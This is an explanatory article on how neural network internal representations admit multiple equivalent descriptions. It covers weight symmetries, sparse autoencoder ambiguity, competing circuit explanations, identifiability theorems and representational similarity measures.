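# Equivalent descriptions of what neural networks learn, and whether the ambiguity is useful

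## What is a network's internal representation, and how can it have several descriptions?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The intermediate steps produce lists of numbers, which are the network's internal representation of the input. Nobody chose in advance what these numbers would mean. They depend on the network's weights, the numerical settings that training gradually adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study these numbers to try to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that a person can follow.

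An internal representation usually has more than one description. Researchers can write it in different coordinates, split it into different parts or explain it by different algorithms, and the network's outputs often give no reason to prefer one version. This raises the questions of how much ambiguity there is and whether it helps or hinders the people who study networks. If it helps, it could be called "productive ambiguity", the philosopher Emily Grosholz's term for reading one notation or figure in several ways at once, where the different readings help to make discoveries. *Productive Ambiguity in Mathematics* (Oliveri, 2011) quotes the example of mathematicians reading one equation both as a set of numbers and as a curve.

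### Layers, activations and directions

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and outputs a new list. The list a layer produces for one input is its activation. Researchers treat activations as vectors and describe them geometrically, because a list of a thousand numbers specifies a point in a thousand-dimensional space, just as two numbers specify a point on a plane.

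An observer can learn little from a single activation. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) defines a layer's representation as a table with one row for each input in a chosen set, so different inputs give a different table. Philosophers of science often use the word differently. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) distinguishes the functional sense, a pattern of activity that affects what a system does, from the relational sense, in which a model stands for something in the world. The dispute over equivalent descriptions is about patterns of activity, so two networks can have quite different representations of the same photograph without either being wrong about it.

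Each position in an activation corresponds to one neuron, or unit of the network, and to one axis of the space. A basis is any set of axes for writing the activations, and in the native basis each axis corresponds to a single neuron. A direction is a fixed mixture of axes, such as two parts of the first to one part of the second.

Networks seem to store much of what they compute along directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features, the properties of the input that a network encodes, as directions. It illustrates this with word embeddings, the vectors that language models use for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a direction for gender. A feature may lie along one neuron's axis, but many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several apparently unrelated things. This is perhaps because of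 superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions.

In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, as a layer in a plain network does. If h is the current vector and F(h) is what the layer computes from it, the layer passes on h + F(h) (notation slightly simplified from *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). This running vector is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the embedding of the input plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and layers read from it and write to it through weighted sums.

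### A rotation with and without a ReLU

Suppose a layer has two neurons, its activation for some input is (3, 1), and the network's output is a weighted sum of the two numbers with weights (1, 2). The output is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. If we rotate the activation by 90 degrees, it becomes (−1, 3), and the same rotation turns the weights into (−2, 1). The output is then (−2)×(−1) + 1×3, which is still 5. The output also stays the same for every other input, because a weighted sum depends only on the lengths of the activation and weight vectors and the angle between them, and rotating both together doesn't change these. A 90-degree rotation only moves the two values to different neurons and flips a sign, but a 45-degree rotation would blend them, so that neither neuron kept its old meaning, and the output would still be 5.

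The turn can change the output if there is a ReLU before the readout. A ReLU is a common nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others as they are. It leaves the original activation (3, 1) unchanged, so the output is still 5. But it changes the turned activation (−1, 3) to (0, 3), and the output drops to 3. New readout weights cannot fix this in general. For example, a second input has activation (3, 2) and output 7. The turn changes its activation to (−2, 3), which the ReLU also sends to (0, 3). The two inputs used to give different outputs, but everything after the ReLU now receives the same activation for both.

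Some changes of coordinates do survive:

| Version | Activation | Readout weights | Output | Output with a ReLU before the readout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | 5 | 5 |
| Turned by 90 degrees | (−1, 3) | (−2, 1) | 5 | 3 |
| Neurons swapped | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| First neuron doubled, its weight halved | (6, 1) | (0.5, 2) | 5 | 5 |

If one layer computes W₁x from an input x and the next computes W₂W₁x, then for any invertible matrix M, replacing the weights with MW₁ and W₂M⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because M⁻¹ and M cancel. Such a change, called a function-preserving reparameterization, alters the internal activations but keeps the output the same for every possible input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list the changes that various architectures permit. Two linear layers in a row permit any invertible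 M. With a ReLU between them, M may reorder the neurons or multiply each by a positive number. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) gives these as the only linear changes compatible with a ReLU.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues call a basis privileged when something about the network, such as an activation function applied to each neuron separately, makes its axes special. An analyst can still record the activations of a ReLU network and rotate them without losing information, since the inverse rotation recovers them exactly. But the rotation makes the rule for the ReLU more complicated. In the native basis the rule is "set negatives to zero", while in a rotated basis it is "rotate back, set negatives to zero, rotate again". The native axes are therefore worth studying as the ones along which the network computes, but whether its features also lie along them is a separate,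 empirical question.

The residual stream has no ReLU acting on it directly, so by the argument above its axes should be arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this on a trained transformer in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They had simplified the model's normalization step, which rescales the vector before each layer reads it, so that it treated every axis the same. They multiplied every matrix that reads from the stream by a random rotation, and every matrix that writes to it by the inverse. The model's prediction error, about 3.02 before the rotation, changed only slightly, by much less than it varies between training runs that start from different random numbers.

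Yet some native axes in trained transformers carry far larger values than the rest, which should not happen if the basis is arbitrary. The three researchers tentatively attribute this to Adam, a widely used procedure for updating weights, because it treats each coordinate separately. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) likewise describes a stream that has no privileged basis before training but has one afterwards. So a trained model can work equally well in any rotated basis and still show traces of the basis it was trained in.

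### Four kinds of multiplicity

Rotation is the mildest way for a network to have several descriptions, but discussions often fail to distinguish it from much more serious cases. It helps to separate translatable descriptions from rival ones. Two descriptions are translatable if a fixed rule turns each into the other without losing anything. They are rivals if both fit the evidence equally well, no such rule connects them, and they disagree about what is inside the network.

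One network written in other coordinates is the clear case of translation. Han took activations of 896 numbers each from a middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and rotated them. The squared difference between the old and new numbers, summed over all the activations, rose to about 700,000, but a measure that compares only how similar the inputs are to one another did not change. In real transformers, however, the normalization step often multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. Han notes that the weights can then absorb most rotations only approximately, though they can always absorb a smaller family of coordinate changes exactly.

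Even with fixed coordinates, the same activations can be split into features in more than one way. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list, its dictionary. If a dictionary contains the directions a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1), the activation (3, 1) equals both 3a + b and 2a + c. Both sums are exact and use two features, but the first includes b where the second includes c. Real dictionaries contain thousands of directions and rebuild activations only approximately, which allows more alternative sums. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly warns against reading a sparse autoencoder as revealing "the" unique feature basis.

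Two dictionaries that list the same directions in a different order, or with some signs reversed, can be translated into each other, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats these differences as trivial when defining a unique answer. In practice, dictionaries differ in more than order and sign. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that on average 47 of the 50 most important features in one training run had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. They trace the excess to very large activations that put almost all of the variation along a single direction, which each run rebuilds from a different set of features. Handling that direction separately raised the share of top features common to both runs from between 4 and 39.5% to between 73 and 99.5% in the affected models, so much of the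 disagreement was an artefact of the original method. The remaining disagreement is between dictionaries that fit equally well but can't be fully translated into each other, because some features in one have no counterpart in the other.

In the third situation, two networks behave the same way but differ internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones should have offspring. The other started with random weights and was trained conventionally to reproduce the finished picture. The skull's left–right symmetry appears in the early layers of the bred network, but only at the output of the trained one. Changing a single weight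 in the bred network can alter the height of the mouth and still leave a recognisable skull, whereas changing a weight in the trained network almost always breaks the symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues think it unlikely that the second network is the first one described in coordinates that make it look disordered. The disorder persisted when they viewed the activations along their main axes of variation, and also when they changed the weights in random directions, a test that favours no basis. The networks are tiny and the comparison is partly visual, but rotating the activations would not by itself change a network's response to random weight changes this drastically.

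Whether one such network's representation can be translated into another's depends on the layer and the conditions. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under standard assumptions that rule out degenerate cases, an invertible linear map plus a shift connects the final-layer representations of any two models with equivalent behaviour. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows how much representations can vary without such assumptions. It arranges the hidden activations of two-layer linear networks in the shape of an elephant without changing the output on the training data. A hidden layer may also carry information about the input that the task never uses. If one network keeps that information and the other discards it, no rule can reconstruct the first network's representation from the second's.

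Differences of this sort are facts about the networks, and someone who can look inside can find them. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) demonstrates this with two systems, one with feedback loops and one a simple forward chain. Their input–output behaviour is identical, so observing the outputs cannot distinguish them, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct system after about 17 trials.

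Looking inside a network may not show which of several algorithms it uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a very small network to compute XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can compute XOR as "at least one, and not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods give the same outputs through different intermediate steps, and a claim about how the network works is a claim about those steps.

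Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits (parts of the network) that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly with everything else removed. Each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in more than 500 consistent ways, on average. The researchers also tested two candidate algorithms by changing matching internal variables in each algorithm and the network, then checking whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly at many different locations in the network.

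Méloux and colleagues excluded pairs of explanations that are compatible because they answer different questions or work at different levels of detail. They count two explanations as incompatible only if both address the same behaviour with the same method of simplification, but posit different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By that standard, most of the explanations they found were incompatible. Exhaustive counts are feasible only in toy networks, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports findings that suggest the problem persists in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The competing explanations also remain candidates only because they pass the tests in use. A stricter test, such as one requiring an explanation to account for every internal state and not just the chosen ones, might eliminate some of them. But no test could eliminate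 one of two coordinate systems related by a rotation, because they agree on every measurement.

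## How far does a network's behaviour determine its internal representation?

A network's outputs never fix its activations completely, because in every standard architecture some changes to the weights alter the activations without altering the outputs. The remaining freedom depends on the layer and on what else is known about the network. If two language models make exactly the same predictions, then under a mild condition their final-layer representations differ only by an invertible linear map. Earlier layers can differ far more, unless something besides the outputs, such as a preference for small weights, constrains them. If the predictions are only nearly the same, even the guarantee for the final layer can fail.

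### Exact symmetries

Swapping neurons along with their weights, as in the earlier table, leaves the network's output unchanged for any activation function that treats all neurons alike, because the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, which is more than 3.6 million for ten neurons.

Rescaling a neuron's weights without changing the network's output requires a ReLU or another activation function that scales the same way. Multiplying a number by a positive α doesn't change its sign, so ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z). Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights by α therefore multiplies its activation by α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α cancels the change. A negative α doesn't work, because the ReLU would then zero the inputs it used to pass. A sigmoid doesn't work either, because doubling its input doesn't double its output.

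Braun and colleagues also change the number of neurons. A new neuron with zero outgoing weights can have any incoming weights, so it adds an arbitrary pattern to the representation without affecting the output. Splitting a neuron into two copies, each with its outgoing weights halved, also leaves the output unchanged. They also include changes to the input weights along directions that never occur in the data, such as a pixel that is black in every image. This last equivalence is weaker because it holds only as long as the pixel stays black.

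Rotating the residual stream (rotations here include reflections) requires compensating changes throughout a transformer. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) writes a block as F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where W_in reads from the stream, σ is the activation function and W_out writes to the stream. The inverse of a rotation Q is its transpose Qᵀ. If the stream carries Qx instead of x, we compensate by replacing W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with Q W_out. The block's neurons then receive W_in QᵀQx = W_in x, as before. The rotation failed in the earlier two-neuron example because of the ReLU, but here the ReLU acts inside the block, where the values are not rotated.

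The block now outputs QF(x), so the stream becomes Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x)), which is the old stream rotated. The contributions from every layer are summed in the stream, so they must all be in the same coordinates. *ARO* (2026) therefore applies one rotation to all the matrices that read from or write to the stream.

The type of normalization before each block determines which rotations of the activations can leave the network's behaviour unchanged. RMSNorm divides an activation vector x by its root-mean-square size, which is ‖x‖/√d for d coordinates. Rotation preserves length, so RMSNorm divides both (3, 1) and its 90° rotation (−1, 3) by √5. Rotating before normalizing therefore gives the same result as rotating afterwards. *SliceGPT* (2024) bases its "computational invariance" theorem on this fact.

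RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, called a gain, and this scaling does not commute with rotation. With gains of 2 and 1, (3, 1) becomes (6, 1), and rotating that by 90° counterclockwise gives (−1, 6). Rotating first gives (−1, 3), which the gains change to (−2, 3). Multiplying the gains into the adjacent weight matrices before rotating, as *QuaRot* (2024) describes, leaves an RMSNorm without gains, which commutes with any rotation. Han's warning, that real transformers absorb most rotations only approximately, applies to models that keep the gains as a separate step.

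LayerNorm, the older alternative, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This changes (3, 1) to (1, −1), which a quarter turn then takes to (1, 1). Applying the quarter turn first gives (−1, 3), and subtracting the mean then gives (−2, 2), which points in a different direction. Subtracting the mean removes whatever lies along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, admits only rotations R that leave this direction in place, R**1** = **1**. In many dimensions, this restriction removes little of the freedom to rotate. A rotation of a thousand-dimensional space has 499,500 free angles, and keeping one direction fixed removes 999 of them.

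Rewriting the network in an equivalent form removes this restriction. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives a formula that splits LayerNorm into a centring matrix, an RMSNorm, and a learned scale and offset. The neighbouring linear layers can absorb the centring matrix and the scale, after which any rotation is allowed again. According to the same paper, Q can also be rectangular, which gives a model with a wider residual stream and the same function, so outputs don't determine the number of coordinates either.

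Engineers already use these symmetries. *SliceGPT* uses rotations to shrink models by deleting rows and columns of their weight matrices, and *QuaRot* uses them to remove unusually large values so that models can run on four-bit numbers.

### Linear networks and the size of the weights

If two layers have no nonlinearity between them, any invertible matrix Q can transform the hidden layer without changing the network's function, because the weights QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ compute the same function as W₁ and W₂. Q could stretch the hidden layer a thousandfold in one direction and shrink it in another. Rotations preserve the distances between the hidden representations of inputs, but a general Q does not, so two networks can give the same output for every input while differing in which inputs they represent as similar.

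Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, ask what removes this freedom. Their networks learn the properties of items, such as that a canary can fly. The singular value decomposition USVᵀ splits the required map into independent input–output links, whose strengths are the entries of S. The possible weights are then W₁ = Q√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix. Saxe et al. prove that if these weights have the smallest possible sum of squares, Q must be a rotation.

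A network with one hidden neuron shows why. To compute y = 4x, its two weights must multiply to 4. Weights of 4 and 1 have a sum of squares of 17, while 2 and 2 have the minimum, 8. The only other pair that reaches 8 is −2 and −2, which differs by a sign flip, the one-dimensional version of a reflection. The same argument works in matrix form for networks with many neurons. Starting from the minimum, any stretching that makes one layer's weights smaller makes the other's larger by more.

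This also determines which inputs have similar hidden activations. If the columns of H are the hidden activations for a set of inputs X, then HᵀH contains the inner product of every pair of activation vectors, and it equals XᵀV√S(QᵀQ)√S VᵀX. When Q is a rotation, QᵀQ is the identity, so all minimum-norm networks have the same HᵀH. For uncorrelated inputs, the corresponding matrix for the outputs is the square of HᵀH. An observer who knew that the weights were as small as possible could therefore calculate the hidden similarities from the network's behaviour alone.

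Saxe and colleagues trained four networks, each with 32 hidden neurons, to learn seven properties of four items. Two started from tiny random weights and two from large ones, and all four learned the same input-output map. In the two that started from tiny weights, individual neurons responded differently, but the similarities between the items' hidden representations were nearly identical. The two that started from large weights differed in both respects. Training from small weights tends to find small-weight solutions, so a network's hidden layer can depend as much on its starting weights as on what it learned.

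Inserting an invertible Q does not exhaust the possibilities. The first layer may also pass on information that the task never uses, as long as the second layer ignores or cancels it. Braun and colleagues worked out the full set of optimal weights for two-layer linear networks and divided it into four types:

| Type of solution | What it minimizes besides the training error | Similarities between inputs in the hidden layer |
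| --- | --- | --- |
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the combined map W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activations and of W₂ | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W₁ and W₂ | Fixed by the training data |

The last two types of solution generally fix different similarities, but they coincide when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. So the representation for a task depends on which quantity the network keeps small, even among solutions determined only up to rotation.

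Two networks can also have the same hidden layer but compute different functions, because they can differ only in W₂. Braun and colleagues simulated random walks through the sets of solutions and measured how well a linear regression could predict one network's hidden activations from another's. The accuracy depended mainly on the types of the two solutions, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function. Predictions were most often good when made from least-squares solutions, which carry irrelevant information about the input and so give the regression more to predict from. A high score is therefore weak evidence that two networks compute the same function.

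Braun and colleagues considered whether robustness to noise could explain why trained networks so often have representations that reflect the task, and found that the answer depends on where the noise enters. Noise added to the input passes through the whole map, so the expected extra error is proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖², the squared size of the combined map. In the one-neuron example, a disturbance e in the input becomes 4e in the output whether the weights are 2 and 2 or 4 and 1. Input noise therefore favours least-squares solutions and leaves the hidden layer almost unconstrained. Good performance on new data doesn't constrain the hidden layer either.

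Noise in the weights has a different effect, because the hidden activation multiplies any error in W₂, and W₂ multiplies any error in W₁. For an input of 1 and small, independent errors of equal variance, the expected squared error is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 8 for one pair and 17 for the other. In general, weight noise adds the least error in the minimum representation-norm solutions, where the data determine the similarities between hidden representations. If a brain or a training procedure has to tolerate errors in the connections, that requirement would push different networks towards the same representation, up to rotation.

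The pattern partly carried over to networks with ReLUs. Braun and colleagues trained eight networks with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits, then rewrote them using exact symmetries, which leave the outputs unchanged. Under weight noise, the rescaled versions and those with added or duplicated neurons lost accuracy faster than the originals. The versions with duplicated neurons lost it more slowly than the other two, because the noise in the copies partly averages out. Input noise hurt only the versions whose weights had been altered on unused input directions.

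"Almost arbitrary" describes the solutions that exist, and training may never reach most of them. Braun and colleagues assume no particular learning algorithm, and they deliberately constructed the strange hidden layers they display. Their result shows that a network's outputs alone cannot rule out such layers, so an argument that they don't occur has to rely on something else, such as small starting weights, a penalty on large weights, or noise.

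### Why equal predictions fix the final layer

Behaviour determines more about the final layer of a language model, because a fixed formula turns that layer into predictions. The model computes a vector f(x) from the text x, and has a learned vector g(y) for each possible next token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where · is the dot product. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, show that GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and many image classifiers have this form. They prove that if two such models, with vectors f(x) and f′(x), give the same probabilities for every input, then f′(x) = Af(x), where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for all inputs.

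The proof takes a few lines. To get probabilities, each model divides exp(f(x)·g(y)) by a sum over all labels. Taking the ratio of the probabilities of two labels, a and b, cancels this sum, and the logarithm of the ratio is

log p(a|x) − log p(b|x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).

Since the two models agree on all probabilities, they agree on this quantity:

(g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).

This is one linear equation for the unknown vector f′(x). If f′(x) has M coordinates, M independent equations determine it, and each pair of labels gives one equation. For M pairs, the first model's difference vectors g(a) − g(b) form the columns of a matrix L, and the second model's form the columns of L′. The M equations are then L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x). If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x), so A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ. This matrix depends only on label vectors, so it is the same for every input.

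For example, suppose two models each have three labels and two coordinates. The first has label vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second has (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). If f(x) = (2, 3) for some input x, the first model's log-ratios of the second and third labels to the first are 2 and 3. The second model matches them only if 2f′₁ = 2 and f′₁ + f′₂ = 3, so f′(x) = (1, 2). For any input, matching the log-ratios gives f′₁ = f₁/2 and f′₂ = f₂ − f₁/2. Unlike a rotation, this map changes lengths and angles, so the distance between two texts can differ between models with identical predictions.

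The converse also holds, because replacing f with Af and g with (Aᵀ)⁻¹g leaves every product f(x)·g(y) unchanged. The predictions therefore determine f up to an invertible linear map, but no further. The proof doesn't depend on how the network computes f, so the two models may have different architectures and depths.

The requirement that L and L′ be invertible is called the diversity condition. It needs at least M + 1 labels, with vectors that differ in all M directions. (A later version also requires the vectors f(x) to span the whole space, since otherwise the data leave part of A undetermined.) GPT-2 has more than enough labels, since it has about 50,000 tokens and its final-layer vectors contain at most a few thousand numbers. Roeder and colleagues point out that randomly chosen label vectors satisfy the condition with probability 1.

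If the third label is removed from the example, only 2f′₁ = f₁ remains, and nothing constrains the second coordinate of either model. One model could use it to store the brightness of an image and the other could fill it with noise, and no linear map would relate their representations. Similarly, a ten-class image classifier's predictions supply at most nine independent log-ratios, so if its final layer has 50 coordinates, at least 41 dimensions are unconstrained. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, describe an extension of the theorem in which the linear relation still holds on a subspace. The extension also allows final layers of different widths to be compared.

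Nelson and colleagues study the earlier layers, which reach the output through further nonlinear steps. They assume that the part of the network after the chosen layer nearly preserves distances between nearby points, stretching or shrinking them by a factor of at most 1 + L. If two such networks have the same outputs, their representations at that layer agree up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). The error is zero when L = 0 but grows quickly, since the square root is already 0.14 for 1% distortion and 0.46 for 10%.

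This is compatible with the almost arbitrary hidden layers that Braun and colleagues describe. A readout that undoes an arbitrary arrangement generally has to distort distances a great deal, and the assumption rules out such readouts. Whether real networks satisfy the assumption is an open question. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to test, but note that several common training techniques push networks towards it.

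### Nearly equal predictions

Two separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities, so the theorem is useful in practice only if it still holds approximately when the probabilities differ slightly. Such differences are usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log p(y|x) − log p′(y|x) over labels drawn from the first model. Standard training lowers the KL divergence between the data and the model. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while their final-layer representations are far from linearly related.

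The construction starts with a classifier whose label vectors all have length ρ and point in different directions. The model predicts the label whose vector is closest to f(x). A second model assigns the same directions to different labels, and each input's f(x) moves with its predicted label. Both models therefore predict the same label for every input, but each label has different neighbours in the two models, so the second most likely label differs. As ρ grows, the predicted label's probability approaches 1 in both models, so the differences between their output probabilities shrink, while the vectors f(x) stay the same.

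In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation, a score that is 1 when two representations are linearly related, never rose above 0.001. This happens because the proof of the exact theorem relies on log-ratios, which are sensitive to tiny probabilities that barely affect the KL divergence. If one model gives a label a probability of one in a million and the other one in a billion, the log-ratios differ by about 6.9, but the effect on the KL divergence is negligible.

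Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one network, the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships; in another, between automobiles and horses. Their test losses were almost the same, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between them was only 0.55. This is evidence that equally good networks can arrange their classes differently. It is not an instance of the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, which is not small. The final layer also had only two dimensions, which almost forces the classes to line up around a circle. In tests on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar predictions and representations.

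A follow-up paper identifies a kind of closeness that does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the logits, the raw scores f(x)·g(y) from which a model computes its probabilities, after shifting them so that they average zero for each input. The squared logit distance d² is the sum of the squared differences over all labels, averaged over inputs. For final layers with m dimensions, they prove that

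mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ),

where μ is the variance of the logits along the weakest of the m directions they vary in. If m = 10, μ = 1 and d² = 0.5, for example, the correlation is at least 0.95. The guarantee weakens as μ shrinks, because a direction that barely affects the logits can change a lot without increasing their distance. A second theorem bounds the error of the specific linear map from the exact proof, again in proportion to the logit distance.

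A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance only if every label always has a probability of at least some τ > 0. The theorem then gives d² ≤ (4 (log τ)²/τ) × KL. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor multiplying the KL divergence is at least 23 million, which is too large to give a usable guarantee for language models. Nielsen and colleagues also show that a much better dependence on τ is unlikely, because the bound for a closely related divergence is tight up to logarithmic terms.

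This matters for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to copy the predictions of a larger "teacher". The standard method minimizes the KL divergence between their predictions. The 2026 paper compares this with minimizing the squared logit distance on three data sets: synthetic points with seven labels, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), and SUB (generated bird images in 33 classes). Each SUB image also has an attribute, such as the colour of the crest, and a linear rule could recover these attributes from the trained teacher's final layer.

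| Data set | Student matches | Label accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher | Accuracy of a linear rule for the attribute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | Probabilities (KL) | 99.9% | 0.58 | n/a |
| Synthetic | Logits | 99.9% | 0.999 | n/a |
| CIFAR-100 | Probabilities (KL) | 48.0% | 0.52 | n/a |
| CIFAR-100 | Logits | 49.3% | 0.76 | n/a |
| SUB | Probabilities (KL) | 93% | 0.42 | 6% |
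| SUB | Logits | 92% | 0.99 | 72% |

On SUB, the KL student named the birds slightly better than its teacher, which scored 91%, but its final layer had lost almost all information about the attributes. The teacher's accuracy on attributes was 92%, and guessing would give 3%. Presumably the attributes affected the teacher's predictions mostly through small differences between the probabilities of unlikely species, to which the KL divergence gives little weight. The paper proves that if a linear rule can recover a concept from the teacher, some linear rule can recover it from the student, with an error bounded by a multiple of d².

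The experiment does not fully isolate the cause. On the synthetic data and SUB, the students that matched logits also ended with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimize it. Part of their advantage may therefore come from easier optimization rather than from the choice of distance measure. Only the CIFAR-100 students differed in size from their teachers, and Nielsen and colleagues have yet to test language models. They also note that if the teacher's scores for unlikely labels are mostly noise, a student that matches logits copies the noise.

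A student's accuracy is poor evidence that it shares its teacher's internal structure. A linear rule for detecting a concept in the teacher may have no working counterpart in a student that gives nearly the same answers, so anyone relying on such a rule would have to recheck it on the student.

Conversely, copying a network's representation can fail to reproduce its predictions. Han damaged language models and then restored their hidden layers until they scored about 0.99 out of 1 against the original on a similarity measure that ignores rotation. The restored models still hardly ever chose the same next token as the original. When Han matched the output probabilities instead, the models chose the same token 98% of the time, although their hidden layers were no better aligned than before. Han argues that a layer's activations produce the right output only in combination with the weights applied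 to them. Rotating the activations leaves the similarity score perfect, but the next layer then produces the wrong output unless its weights are rotated to match.

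## When do similarity measures count two representations as the same?

A similarity measure reduces two representations to one number, and its formula determines which differences between them don't affect that number. Rotating a representation doesn't change the score Han used on damaged language models, while applying any invertible linear map doesn't change the canonical correlation Nielsen and colleagues used on final layers. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* argues that a measure should be invariant to exactly the transformations that the researcher regards as producing equivalent representations. A measure with too much invariance misses real differences, and one with too little counts equivalent representations as different. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) cites a review that lists over thirty similarity measures.

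### Seven common measures

Let X and Y hold the activations of two layers for the same n inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. Researchers usually centre each column by subtracting its mean, so that adding the same vector to every row has no effect. Below, ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X.

Three of the measures fit a map from one representation to the other. Linear regression predicts each column of X as a weighted sum of the columns of Y, and its score is the share of variance explained:

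R² = 1 − min_B ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖².

An invertible linear change to Y doesn't affect the score, because the weights B can undo it. A change to X can affect the score, because stretching a column of X makes errors in that column count for more. The score also depends on the direction of prediction. If Y contains everything in X plus something else, Y predicts X perfectly but X doesn't predict Y perfectly.

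Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two representations symmetrically. It finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly with each other, then the next such pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations, (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ)/p, where p is the number of columns in the narrower representation. Because the weights on both sides are unrestricted, applying an invertible linear map to either representation does not change the score. Two variants are meant to reduce the influence of noise. SVCCA first discards the directions with the least variance, typically keeping 99% of the total, and PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of X.

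Procrustes distance allows only a rotation Q (or a reflection) and measures what is left over:

d² = min_Q ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*,

where ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Researchers often rescale X and Y to ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1 beforehand, which removes differences in overall size and keeps d² between 0 and 2.

Another approach avoids matching units by comparing inputs with one another inside each representation. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), from neuroscience, computes a distance or similarity for every pair of inputs in X, does the same in Y, and correlates the two lists of n(n − 1)/2 numbers. Its invariances depend on which measure is used. Rotation preserves Euclidean distances, but the original version used the Pearson correlation between activation vectors, which subtracts each vector's mean over the units. Most rotations change that correlation, for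 the same reason that they don't commute with LayerNorm.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to compare networks. Its linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The numerator of CKA can be computed in two equivalent ways. One is to sum the squared inner products between every unit of X and every unit of Y. The other is to multiply the inner product of each pair of inputs in X by the inner product of the same pair in Y, then sum over all pairs. CKA is 1 when the inner products between inputs in X are proportional to those in Y.

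Nearest-neighbour overlap compares only each input's closest neighbours. For each input, it finds the k nearest neighbours in X and the k nearest in Y, then divides the number of inputs on both lists by the number on at least one. The score is the average over all inputs.

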